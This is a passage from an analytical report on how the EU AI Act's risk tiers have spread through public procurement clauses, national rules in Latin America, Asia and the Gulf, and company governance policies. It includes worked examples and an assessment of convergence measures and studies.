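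| Human oversight | Let staff override or stop the tool | Caseworkers with the time and training to do so |
| Logs | Record events and hand over the logs when the contract ends | The optional right to see the logs in real time |
| Explanation (optional) | Help to explain individual decisions, if necessary with the source code | The decision to include this clause at all |
| Audit | Answer questions, open its premises and make staff available for interviews | Money for the auditor, and a price for refusing |

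The accuracy row is probably the most important. If the ministry leaves that annex blank, the supplier has promised only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Eight months after delivery, the ministry finds in its logs that the tool has wrongly flagged 42 of 600 eligible single parents, or 7% instead of 2%. It orders an audit, but the supplier cites trade secrets and refuses to let the auditor interview its developers.

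Under the clauses, the refusal is itself a breach. The ministry records it in an audit report and sets a reasonable deadline, such as 30 days. If the supplier still refuses when the deadline passes, it is automatically in default. The ministry may also publish the report's conclusions, which other potential customers would read.

The clauses do not specify remedies for a supplier's default. They are a schedule to a larger contract, which has to contain those remedies. Without them, the ministry would have to rely on general contract law and perhaps spend years in court. If the main contract lets the ministry withhold the monthly fee of €50,000, charge €2,000 for each day of default and terminate after 60 days, the refusal will have cost the supplier about €220,000 by the time the ministry can terminate.

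Whether the supplier gives in depends on what it expects the ministry to do next. The ministry can switch the tool off and terminate the contract if it has kept enough caseworkers to process applications by hand. If it let them go when the tool arrived, the supplier knows that termination would delay people's rent payments.

The wording could also limit what the ministry can do. The clauses allow one audit per calendar year, plus one when the system changes substantially, so a supplier that had passed an audit in January could lawfully refuse another that August. Read literally, automatic default applies only to breaches of the audit clause, so if the tool were biased, the ministry would have to rely on a separate duty to take corrective action. The single parents are not parties to the contract, and in most legal systems they could not enforce it even if they knew about it.

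### Chile's year of compulsory terms

Chile has gone further than its neighbours in making such terms compulsory. In December 2022 its procurement agency, ChileCompra, issued standard tender terms that state bodies had to use for data science and AI projects. The agency wrote them with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private university, according to the OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*. The terms applied to particular types of service, such as profiling users, detecting fraud and building predictive models, and did not sort purchases into the EU's tiers.

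The EU's clauses cannot have been the model, because their first version came out four months later. fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's programme on responsible AI, names its own tools and those of the World Economic Forum as the project's starting point.

*When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024) describes how one agency, SUSESO, bought AI under these terms. SUSESO hears appeals over medical leave, mostly from people on low incomes, and its roughly 80 claims processors handled about 200,000 claims in a year. It ordered a model to speed up those claims and an audit of a model it already used for work-related mental illness. The suppliers had to document accuracy, transparency and bias, and the university's public innovation lab helped with the tests.

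One of the tests, the statistical parity difference, subtracts one group's approval rate from another's. Another, the disparate impact ratio, divides one rate by the other. If a model approved 72% of men's claims and 60% of women's, the difference would be 12 percentage points and the ratio 0.83. Neither number shows whether the model is unfair, since the two groups may have filed different kinds of claims, but the agency can ask the supplier to explain a gap of that size.

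Rodrigo Moya, who ran the projects at SUSESO, thought the terms gave too much weight to price and too little to a supplier's experience with bias and data protection. But he thought they had given suppliers a reason to build AI responsibly, partly by forcing them to analyse and document the impact of their systems. The terms also helped persuade colleagues in finance that this mattered. They did not cover how staff should use a model's output, and Moya worried that a good fairness score could be used to argue for removing the human decision altogether. This is one official's account, given before the claims model was in use, so it is better evidence about the tender than about what happened to claimants.

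ChileCompra revoked the terms in December 2023, along with other templates, to adapt them to a new procurement law, and did not bring them back. Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, an entry in a Colombian database, lists them as mandatory but no longer in force. ChileCompra replaced them with guidance, which it updated in March 2026. The OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) classes the guidance as non-binding. The guidance suggests clauses on algorithmic audits and data-protection impact assessments, with most emphasis on projects that use personal data, are technically complex or automate decisions.

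Individual buyers can still set conditions. OEI (2026), an organisation of Ibero-American states, issued a tender for an AI tool for Chile's school inspectorate, with separate sections on responsible AI and on reporting security incidents. Chile's AI bill was still in the Senate in April (Guerra, 2026, *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*), so a supplier's firmest AI-specific duties probably come from tenders like this one.

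### The Gulf, Thailand, Colombia and Brazil

Bahrain and Dubai tested guidelines for AI procurement before the EU had AI risk tiers. In 2019 Bahrain's government and the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority were among the first to pilot the World Economic Forum's guidelines on buying AI, according to Al-Khalifa's *FALQs*, a Law Library of Congress post on Gulf AI rules. The Forum published ten guidelines in 2020 to help officials define what they need and spot the risks.

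*Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), a Colombian study, reports that the Forum drew on pilots in the United Kingdom and on workshops in Bahrain, India and the UAE. The Gulf workshops may not count as pilots, since a workshop can change how officials think about a tender but leaves no clause for an outsider to check. Al-Khalifa's list of Saudi and Emirati instruments, as of late 2024, includes no procurement rule, and neither country is known to have tied its tenders to a risk level since.

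Thailand's draft AI act would go further by letting a national committee designate "contract-controlled AI businesses" among companies that serve government or critical infrastructure, and then prescribe terms for their contracts. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, these terms would cover data processing, risk management, security, changes, termination and the supplier's obligations after termination. Thai consumer law already treats a prescribed term as part of a contract that omits it. If the AI act worked the same way, a prescribed audit clause would apply even if an inexperienced buyer forgot it or bargained it away. Coverage would depend on the customer, so a payroll tool for a power company could face mandatory terms while a hiring tool for a supermarket chain faced none.

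In Colombia, the inspector general and the ombudsman issued Joint Directive 007 in 2025. It sets minimum standards of algorithmic transparency and requires specific clauses in contracts that involve algorithmic systems. According to Bonilla Prieto and colleagues, the duty applies to algorithmic systems generally and does not depend on a tier. The inspector general can discipline public officials, so an official who leaves the clauses out may be at greater risk than the supplier. The procurement agency is also preparing legal guidelines on buying AI, as the national AI policy directs, and the study by Bonilla Prieto and colleagues is meant to inform them. The study counts 101 articles in the AI Act, which has 113, so the agency may have worked partly from a second-hand summary.

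Bonilla Prieto and colleagues found no regulation specific to buying AI anywhere in Latin America. Brazil's courts come closest to a tiered purchasing rule, because a National Justice Council resolution requires them to classify the tools they buy as well as those they build. The resolution does not bind any other part of the Brazilian state.

### Do governments record the risk level?

An outsider who wants to challenge a ministry's classification of an AI tool first has to know that the tool exists and which tier the ministry put it in. Public registers of government AI could provide both facts, but they rarely record the tier. Das and Guha examined 8,368 records from 17 registers and inventories covering 72 countries. Nearly all the records named the responsible organisation. Only the Dutch and American registers included questions about risk, and only the American one included a question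 about how people could appeal.

Latin America's registers, including those of Brazil, Chile and Colombia, have no field for risk, and neither does Singapore's. So governments that debate tiers in their parliaments do not publish a tier for the systems they run themselves. They may record tiers internally, but outsiders cannot check them.

The two registers that include a risk field are hard to compare. Das and Guha grouped questions by subject, so a shared "risk" field may hold a category in one register and a paragraph of text in another. American agencies mark some uses as "high-impact", a term defined in White House rules that does not correspond to the EU's list. The American inventory also has the most fields, 21 of the 23 in the comparison, but agencies filled in only about 55% of them on average. Argentina's register has five fields, all of them filled in.

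Registers also miss systems. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory register of uses. They also compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch register with the 168 Dutch entries in a European database and could confirm only nine matches. Some of the gap comes from differences in naming and definitions. Still, someone looking for a ministry's screening tool could search either source and not find it.

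An optional provision in the EU's clauses lets the buyer publish the technical file and instructions in a register and requires the supplier to help with registration. A ministry could add the tier and the reasons for it to the register at almost no cost.

### Where contracts stop working

Procurement contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so the Singapore firm's CV-ranking tool could carry every high-risk duty when a ministry in Bogotá uses it to hire clerks, but none when a nearby retailer uses it to hire cashiers. Some government use is also not covered, because no one writes a tender when an official pastes case files into a free chatbot or when a supplier adds an AI feature to software the ministry bought years earlier.

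Buyers also often lack the knowledge to use the powers they negotiate. SUSESO had a university lab at its weekly project meetings, but most agencies have no such help. Colombia's technology ministry estimates internally that only about 30% of the country's public bodies have innovation labs that experiment with AI. Having a lab is a crude measure of expertise, but an agency that has never tested a model will struggle to choose an error rate for the annex. A small country's ministry may be unable to negotiate these powers with a large cloud company, which can insist on its own standard terms.

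Clauses also go unenforced because the official who would have to declare a supplier in default is often the one who chose the supplier. Declaring a default means admitting a mistake, stopping a service and possibly going to court, while doing nothing usually has little consequence for the official. A national audit office or an ombudsman has less to lose. The EU's clauses allow an independent auditor, but the buyer decides whether to order an audit, so a ministry that wanted a real check would have to give that decision to someone outside the project before signing the contract.

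## Tiers in company policy outside the EU

Companies also use the EU's tiers in their internal rules, including companies that have never sold anything to a government. A firm in São Paulo or Tokyo may cite the AI Act in its annual report because the Act binds it (its system or the system's output reaches the EU), because a customer demanded it in a contract, or because the firm chose a single standard for all its markets.

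The CV-ranking tool could involve all three. The Act itself will bind the Singapore firm in Madrid. If the firm buys its text-extraction software from a small company in Bangalore, that company will have to share technical information even if it has no customers in Europe, because Article 25 of the Act calls for a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The Singapore firm might also run the same checks on the version it sells in Jakarta, although the Act does not require it to.

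Only the Jakarta decision is a de facto Brussels effect in the strict sense. EU rules have spread when a company applies its high-risk procedure to systems with no connection to the EU, such as a hiring tool used only in Lima. A company that reserves the procedure for systems sold in the EU is only complying with the Act.

### From 2,972 companies to about 96

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) has the largest count of companies that cite the Act. The study used a language model to review the public documents of 2,972 companies, such as annual reports and AI policies, recording only practices they stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

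Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% named the AI Act, 12% the NIST framework and 10% the ISO/IEC AI standards. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on the same project's July analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that 47% of the companies citing the Act are based outside the EU.

Thirteen per cent of the 2,972 companies is about 386, 53% of those is about 205, and 47% of those is about 96. So roughly 3% of the sample cites the Act from outside the EU. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true count could be anywhere from 91 to 102 companies.

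One page of the Foundation's report gives the share of companies that name a framework as 28.7% instead of 13%. This is almost certainly an error, because the text beside it says that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework, and the report's sector figures cannot produce an overall share of 28.7%. The report later gives 28.7% as the share of companies with AI impact assessments that also have a policy on human oversight.

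The other 109 or so citing companies are in the EU. The sample includes 676 companies from Europe outside the UK, so at least 16% of the EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4% of companies elsewhere. Most EU companies in the sample still do not mention it.

Outside the EU, the United States has the most companies that cite the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article on the same data. Euronews gives Asia a "citation rate" of 28%, which must be Asia's share of the citing companies outside the EU, or about 27 companies, 2% of the Asian sample. If 28% of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample cited the Act, there would be 358 of them, more than the worldwide total. The report groups companies by continent, so it has no separate figure for the Gulf. The sample includes only 150 Latin American companies, and at the average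 rate outside the EU about six of them would cite the Act.

The sector figures cover frameworks of any kind, not just the Act. Communications companies were the most likely to name one (34.4%), followed by IT (26.6%) and finance (24.1%). Only 9.7% of industrial companies and 2.9% of energy companies did. This ranking does not support Brookings' forecast of a stronger effect on AI built into manufactured goods. But the EU's duties for AI in regulated products start only in August 2028, and manufacturers may not yet have begun to prepare.

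The 3% is probably too high for business as a whole, since the researchers favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. Large companies disclose more: 60% of those worth at least $50 billion report an AI strategy or guidelines, against 33% of those worth under $2 billion. On the other hand, a company can use the EU's tiers internally without disclosing it.

### Citing the Act and acting on it

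A company can cite the Act without sorting its AI systems into tiers. The Foundation's data show how many companies in the whole sample report the practices that tiers depend on, but not whether the companies that cite the Act use tiers.

| What the company reports | Share of sample | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,189 |
| Ability to trace a system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% | 458 |
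| Policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 369 |
| Human rights impact assessments | 7% | 208 |
| Cites the AI Act | 7% | 205 |
| Formal registry of its AI models | 2.7% | 80 |
| Way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% | 68 |

The registry figure matters most for tiers because a company cannot classify systems it does not know it has. Even if all 80 companies with a registry also cited the Act, about 125 of the companies that cited it would have no published registry.

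Hiring is on the EU's high-risk list, and 447 companies in the sample say they use AI tools in human resources. Of these, 7.4% (about 33) report consulting the staff responsible for diversity on AI projects. Most of these companies therefore give outsiders no evidence that anyone with relevant expertise considered whether a tool might score women lower for career breaks.

A company with a blank entry may still have the practice. Few companies have much reason to publish a list of their models, and some would expect it to help competitors. But citing a respected law takes very little effort, while a human oversight policy takes staff time, so the citations probably overstate how much the Act has changed what companies do.

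### Two errors in the press coverage

Companies based outside the EU can still be bound by the Act, according to the Foundation's own report. An American software company with customers in Munich is one example. The companies' locations therefore don't support Euronews's claim that nearly half of those citing the Act "have no legal obligation to follow it". Nobody has published how many of the 96 companies are bound by the Act, but it is probably a large share, since the sample favours large companies and the United States is the biggest source. The number that cite the Act purely by choice could be much smaller than 96.

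Euronews also gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, but the Omnibus had postponed them three days before the article appeared. The data describe companies in 2025, when the high-risk duties were not yet legally required. The companies may have been preparing for those duties or following the parts of the Act already in force, such as the bans. Some may only have wanted to be associated with a well-known law.

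The Brussels Times expects global companies to adopt the Act as their worldwide benchmark, but notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. Makers of large language models have also treated Europe separately at times. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports on a study of 375 models by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which found that 11% reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK. The GDPR explained most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. A company that holds a model back from Europe is avoiding EU rules there rather than applying them everywhere, although most of the models arrived on time.

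### Faint traces in privacy policies

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found even less sign of the Act in AI companies' own legal documents. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 companies in five countries, up to August 2025. Only Mistral named the AI Act, in extra terms that clarify each party's obligations under it. Mistral is French, so by this measure the Act had no influence on the documents of companies outside the EU.

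GDPR language was much easier to find in company documents. Five companies, including China's DeepSeek, identify a "data controller", a term the GDPR defines. OpenAI and Anthropic cite individual GDPR articles on sending data abroad. Some of this wording followed pressure from regulators. OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for using data a month after Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish data regulator took its sister company X to court. Tao and colleagues warn that such timing does not prove that regulators caused the changes. Still, if companies mostly change their documents after a regulator acts, it is not surprising that the documents show so little trace of the high-risk tier, which no regulator can yet enforce.

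The study is weaker evidence about tiers than about the Act's general visibility. Privacy policies explain what happens to personal data, so companies have little reason to mention risk tiers in them. The study also left out usage policies, where an AI company would forbid customers to build, say, a social scoring system. Some companies have begun to replace the names of laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", so a search for the Act's name will miss companies that follow it without naming it. The Foundation's count will miss them too.

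Tao and colleagues also noticed that xAI and Alibaba seem to have lightly adapted a clause about user feedback from Anthropic's policy. If companies borrow tier lists in the same way, a retailer in Jakarta could end up with EU categories by copying an American competitor, without having read the Act.

### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of how systems affect people, and regular internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. Infosys, an Indian IT company, announced its certification in 2024. A supplier can show the same certificate to many buyers instead of answering a separate questionnaire for each.

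The standard has no risk tiers or banned uses. The company sets its own risk criteria and decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. If the Singapore firm applied, the auditor would check that it had assessed the CV tool by its own method, recorded the result and acted on it. The auditor would not decide whether the tool was high-risk by the EU's definition. The firm would have to test for bias against women only if its own procedures required it.

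The certificate also does not give the firm a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards provide that, and the European standards bodies chose to write a separate standard on quality management for the Act. A firm with the certificate would have much of the paperwork ready but would still have to do its own conformity assessment before selling in Madrid.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

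The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers the developers of general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that may pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code are mandatory. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet these duties, while others have to show it some other way. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

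The Act already binds the American signatories because they offer their models in the EU, so signing is mostly a way for them to comply. Any Brussels effect comes afterwards. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test done for the AI Office also covers the version that a customer in Riyadh uses. This effect could be substantial if, as Almada and Radu argue, the underlying models are hard to divide by market.

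The code also uses the word "tier", but for levels of a model's risk rather than the Act's categories of use. Each signatory defines its own levels, mainly by what the model can do, and decides in advance which ones it will accept. A hiring tool built on the model could be high-risk under the Act even if the model were at the lowest level in its developer's scheme.

The code is more useful to other companies as a guide to who should be responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, explains four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee might oversee risk, while the head of research owns the models' risks, a risk officer monitors how the head of research handles them, and auditors check the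 whole arrangement. The people with these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A retailer that buys all its AI could divide responsibility the same way without adopting the rest of the code.

### Who classifies, who refuses, what is logged

Published company policies seldom answer these questions in full. In case studies from a report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, updates its generative AI framework every quarter and reviews its corporate AI policy every year. The Colombian cement company Cementos Argos bases its AI rules on its human rights policy, and Infosys trains its employees through an internal learning platform. None of these three case studies describes a risk tier or identifies anyone who can reject a system.

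G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is one of two AI developers that have published more detail. Its February 2025 safety framework ties a model's dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to levels of protection. A governance board that includes the company's general counsel oversees the framework. If G42 cannot reach the level required for deployment, it must restrict the model's release, and if it cannot secure the model well enough, it must pause further development. The framework also calls for records of test results, risk assessments and incidents, so it covers all three questions, at least on paper.

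Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework in 2024. Naver classifies systems by whether they serve a general or a special purpose and by how much they need safety measures. It re-evaluates its most capable models every three months.

G42 and Naver both signed a set of safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Those commitments are a more likely source for their schemes than the EU's risk tiers. Neither scheme is designed for ordinary business uses. A tool that ranks job applicants has none of the capabilities G42 considers dangerous, so it could be assigned the lowest level of protection and still discriminate.

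To see how a tiered policy that did cover hiring might work, suppose a retail group based in Riyadh copies Annex III into its internal rules and applies them to all its shops, including those in Jakarta. An HR manager who wants the CV-ranking tool enters it in the company's AI register and proposes "limited risk". The data protection officer sees that the Annex III list covers filtering job applications and changes the tier to "high". The manager cannot change it back. The tool then needs test results from the vendor and approval from a committee that includes the legal department.

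The register records the proposed tier, the final tier and the reasons for the change. Once the tool is running, the company also logs each ranking and what the recruiter did with it. Suppose that after six months the log covers 2,500 applications and 200 interviews, and 196 of the interviewees came from the tool's top 250. The recruiters have almost never looked further down the list, so there has been little of the human oversight that justified the approval. The committee can then suspend the tool or make recruiters read a random sample of the low-ranked CVs.

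In the Jakarta shops, this would be a de facto Brussels effect. It would also be stricter than the EU's own procedure in one respect, because someone other than the tool's owner assigns the tier. But the data protection officer works for the company, the chief executive can overrule the committee or shorten the list, and the rejected applicant does not know the register exists.

A company that publishes such a policy takes on somewhat more risk, since some regulators treat a broken public promise as deception. The US Federal Trade Commission has for years brought cases on this basis against companies that violated their own privacy policies. A company that only writes "we align with the EU AI Act" has promised much less, so a regulator would find it hard to show that the company had broken a promise.

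## Convergence: what has become alike and what has not

By late 2026 the label "high-risk" appeared in a Saudi guideline, a Thai draft act, a Brazilian bill, a Peruvian decree and the internal policies of companies on several continents. The shared label alone is not convergence, which Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, define as the growing similarity of policies over time. Anyone who claims convergence therefore has to name a group of countries and at least two dates.

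They also have to choose a measure. Holzinger and Knill, in *Theoretical framework*, a later book chapter, describe several, including these:

- Less variation (sigma-convergence): the countries differ less from one another than they used to.
- Catching up (beta-convergence): countries with weak rules tighten them faster than countries with strict ones.
- Moving towards a model (delta-convergence): the countries get closer to a chosen example, in this case the AI Act.

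These measures can give different results. Suppose the EU's high-risk tier contains ten duties, and three countries had none of them in 2021 but have zero, four and eight by 2026. Their average distance from the EU has fallen from ten duties to six, so they have moved closer to the EU model. But they have also become less like one another, as the standard deviation has risen from zero to 3.3. If they reach six, seven and eight duties by 2030, the countries that were behind will have narrowed the gap, and the standard deviation will have fallen to 0.8.

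When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil, Peru and ASEAN as a group were alike in having no AI risk tiers. All seven now have tiers in guidance, drafts or law, and the tiers differ a great deal. The Brussels effect is the claim that countries move towards the EU's model, so it can be true even if those countries become less like each other.

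These seven also cannot show how far the tiers have spread, which Holzinger and Knill call the scope of convergence, because they were included only if they had adopted or drafted tiers. Many other countries have done neither.

### Five layers, from labels to outcomes

Holzinger and Knill expect governments to converge most on having a policy at all, less on the instruments they choose, and least on the settings of those instruments. A government either has a policy or does not, but it can set a fine at any level. The EU, South Korea, Thailand and Brazil have all chosen fines, but with very different caps. South Korea's AI law caps fines at about €21,000, Thailand's draft at about €130,000 and Brazil's bill at about €8 million. The EU's cap for high-risk breaches is 3% of turnover or €15 million, which is about 700 times South Korea's cap.

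The political scientist Peter Hall argued that settings are the easiest part of a policy to change, which seems to contradict this. Holzinger and Knill reply that he was explaining change within one country. A government can adjust a fine quickly without matching its neighbour's.

Environmental policy shows how much the choice of convergence measure matters. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger's *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence* tracked 40 policies in 24 countries. On average, 11% of the countries had a given policy in 1970 and 78% had it in 2000. The paper calls this adoption rate the "least demanding indicator" because it ignores what each policy requires. Even for policies that no international law required, the rate rose from 33% to 70% during the 1990s, so AI tiers could also spread widely without a treaty. But 21 of the 24 countries were European, and many were EU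 members or hoped to join.

For AI tiers it helps to separate five layers, because governments have borrowed so much of the wording without the rest:

- Labels: do the tiers have the same names?
- Lists of uses: does the same system land in the same tier?
- Duties: do the same people have to do the same things?
- Enforcement: can someone outside the company check, and can anyone impose a penalty?
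- Outcomes: are the people affected by AI systems about equally well protected?

One Argentine bill uses almost the same risk labels as the EU but would impose broader duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative Table* (2025) lists the bill's tiers as minimal or no, limited, high and unacceptable risk, which is nearly the wording of the Commission's pyramid. But the bill would require every system to be registered and undergo an impact assessment before sale. Even a spam filter, which would be minimal risk under both systems, would need an assessment in Argentina, while the EU imposes almost no duties at that level.

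The same split appears in Latin America and the US state of Virginia. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America* found that most of the region's main proposals regulate AI through risk tiers but differ in their institutions and in what they require of companies. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the failed bill with the AI Act and found that the similarities were mostly borrowed definitions and concepts. The bill had about 6,000 words and the Act almost 90,000, so the bill could not have included most of the Act's provisions.

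Countries can also have similar legal protections without sharing the EU's risk labels. Singapore has no high-risk tier, but its workplace fairness law prohibits discrimination in hiring whether a person or software does the screening. A comparison of AI documents alone would miss this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each country's whole portfolio of instruments, though it scores only what the documents provide, not whether anyone enforces it.

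### Seven texts against the EU's five features

The table lists the answers to the five questions about EU ancestry for each text. The answers for Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia describe proposals from 2026 that may still change.

| Text | Status | Banned uses | High-risk list | Duties before release | Check by someone else | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia, AI Ethics Principles | Guidance | In name only | No | Advice only | Unclear | No |
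| ASEAN guide | Guidance | No | No | Advice only | No | No |
| Malaysia, consultation paper | Proposal | By intent | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Thailand, draft act | Draft | Yes | Fields only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia, draft regulation | Draft | Yes | Areas and data types | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Brazil, Senate text | Bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peru, statute and decree | In force, phasing in | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weak | None of its own |

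Several of these entries are open to argument:

- Saudi Arabia: the ban carries no consequence, and SDAIA's power to check companies is undefined.
- Malaysia, bans and list: the ban depends on intent, so no particular use is off limits, and the proposed authority could later name high-risk uses.
- Malaysia, penalty: Rahmat Lim & Partners report that the authority could investigate and issue directions, but mention no fines.
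- Thailand: as Tilleke & Gibbins describe the draft, no system in the named fields is high-risk until a royal decree designates it.
- Indonesia, duties and checks: companies would assess themselves, and ministries would read the answers and pass on complaints. The Mondaq article sees no full licensing or sanctions regime in the draft, which makes the penalty entry closer to "no" than to "yes".
- Peru, duties: the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* lists human oversight, record-keeping and algorithmic transparency for high-risk hiring tools. These mostly matter once a system is running.
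- Peru, checks: the responsible secretariat can ask questions but has to refer a case elsewhere for punishment.

No text in the table combines all five features with legal force. Brazil's bill has all five but is not binding, and Peru's rules bind companies but include no fines of their own. The closest in the region are the rules for Brazil's courts, which have every feature except a penalty of their own but apply only to the judiciary.

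The scores again reflect how strict the rules are more than how much they derive from the EU's. Saudi Arabia gets no clear "yes" despite its borrowed wording, while Malaysia gets two with a ban that draws little from Article 5.

### One CV tool, eight answers

The Singapore firm's CV-ranking tool shows that a shared label leaves much undecided. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives a background-check tool that flags unexplained employment gaps as an example of high-risk AI. A CV tool that marks down women with career breaks would do something very similar. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) expected final guidelines by the end of the year.

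| Text | Label for the ranking tool | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Annex III lists tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates |
| Brazil, Senate text | High-risk | Recruitment is on the list |
| Peru, decree | High-risk | Recruitment is on the list |
| Indonesia, draft | High-risk if its impact may be significant | Employment is a sensitive area |
| Malaysia, paper | High or low | Whether a listed harm, such as breach of a written law, is foreseeable |
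| Thailand, draft | Not high-risk, but possibly banned | The fields omit employment; a separate ban covers broad, unfair discrimination |
| Saudi Arabia, Principles | The retailer's choice | The retailer's view of the effect on "basic rights" |
| ASEAN guide | The company's choice | The company's rating of likelihood and impact |

Malaysia's foreseeability test could favour firms that don't test their tools. If a firm tests its tool, finds that it mishandles sensitive details in some CVs, and realises that this could break data-protection law, the harm is plainly foreseeable and the tool is high-risk. A competitor that never tested its own tool could claim that it foresaw nothing and stay in the low tier. The drafters could prevent this by asking what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and courts may well read "foreseeable" that way anyway.

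Indonesia's draft could treat some simple software more strictly than the EU does. For example, a firm might sell software that converts CVs into a standard format and sorts degrees into categories, without judging anyone. The European Commission's draft suggests that this may count as a preparatory task, which is exempt from the high-risk tier. Indonesia's draft makes any AI system high-risk if it uses "specific personal data". Some CVs contain such data, such as a disability or a criminal record, so the converter would be high-risk in Indonesia if the draft is read literally.

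In December 2026, the same high-risk label has different legal effects in different jurisdictions. The ranking tool is high-risk in the EU, Brazil, Peru and probably Indonesia, but only Peru attaches duties to the label that are already in force or phasing in. The EU's duties start a year from now, and the Brazilian and Indonesian texts are not law.

### What 74 strategies have in common

The largest recent count of similarities covers national AI strategies, which are plans more than rules. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and territories and found 95 with a strategy. After excluding documents that they could not obtain or that were not in English, they had 74, including some updated versions from the same country. They recorded which goals, approaches and principles each one contained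 and added up the results by year of publication.

| Element | Strategies out of 74 |
| --- | --- |
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 each |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts; public consultation | Fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
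| National security as a goal | 15 |

These figures imply that at least 39 strategies endorse ethical AI without any focus on legislation or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence", in which governments share high-level language but not the commitments that would put it into practice. The pattern fits Holzinger and Knill's expectation that similarity decreases as the comparison gets more specific.

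The study is weaker on convergence. If nearly every strategy since 2017 has supported research, governments were already alike on that point and have not become more so. To show a change, the study would have to compare shares in different years, but it includes only three strategies from 2017 and 18 from 2019. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this and avoid percentages, because with three documents one government's choice changes the figure by 33 percentage points. Their charts use raw totals instead, which partly reflect how many strategies were published each year. The English-only rule probably also excluded many Latin American strategies.

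One study found the closest match between national and regional strategies in Africa, and suggests that governments with little AI expertise used the African Union's text as a template. That is plausible for recent strategies such as Kenya's, published in 2025. But Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union's, so some of the similarity must have another cause.

None of the study's main counts concerns risk tiers, so it provides little evidence about the EU's risk pyramid. It does show that governments found it much easier to agree on principles than on whether to regulate at all.

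### Why text similarity can mislead

*Decoding Global AI Governance* (Silva, 2024), a short student abstract, collected 1,065 laws, bills and strategies from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union and compared them using software. The software turned each document into a list of numbers that reflects its words and their context, then calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Identical texts score 100%.

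| Compared with the EU | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Singapore | 88% |
| African Union, Canada | 87% |
| China, Kenya, Nigeria | 85% |
| South Korea | 83% |
| Japan | 82% |
| United States | 81% |
| Australia | 74% |

The ranking makes it hard to accept Silva's view that these scores are evidence of the EU's influence. Singapore comes first, although it declined the EU's model, and China, which wrote its own rules, scores higher than Japan. The abstract also gives no baseline, and if two unrelated documents about AI typically score 80%, most of the scores in the table are noise.

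The method can rate two sentences as similar even when only one of them creates a duty. "Providers must test high-risk systems" and "Providers may test high-risk systems" each have five words and share four, so with simple word counts their cosine similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 80%. Some versions of the method give less weight to common words such as "must" and "may", so they would rate the two sentences as even more alike. Models that take context into account may capture the difference, but they average it with everything else in a long document.

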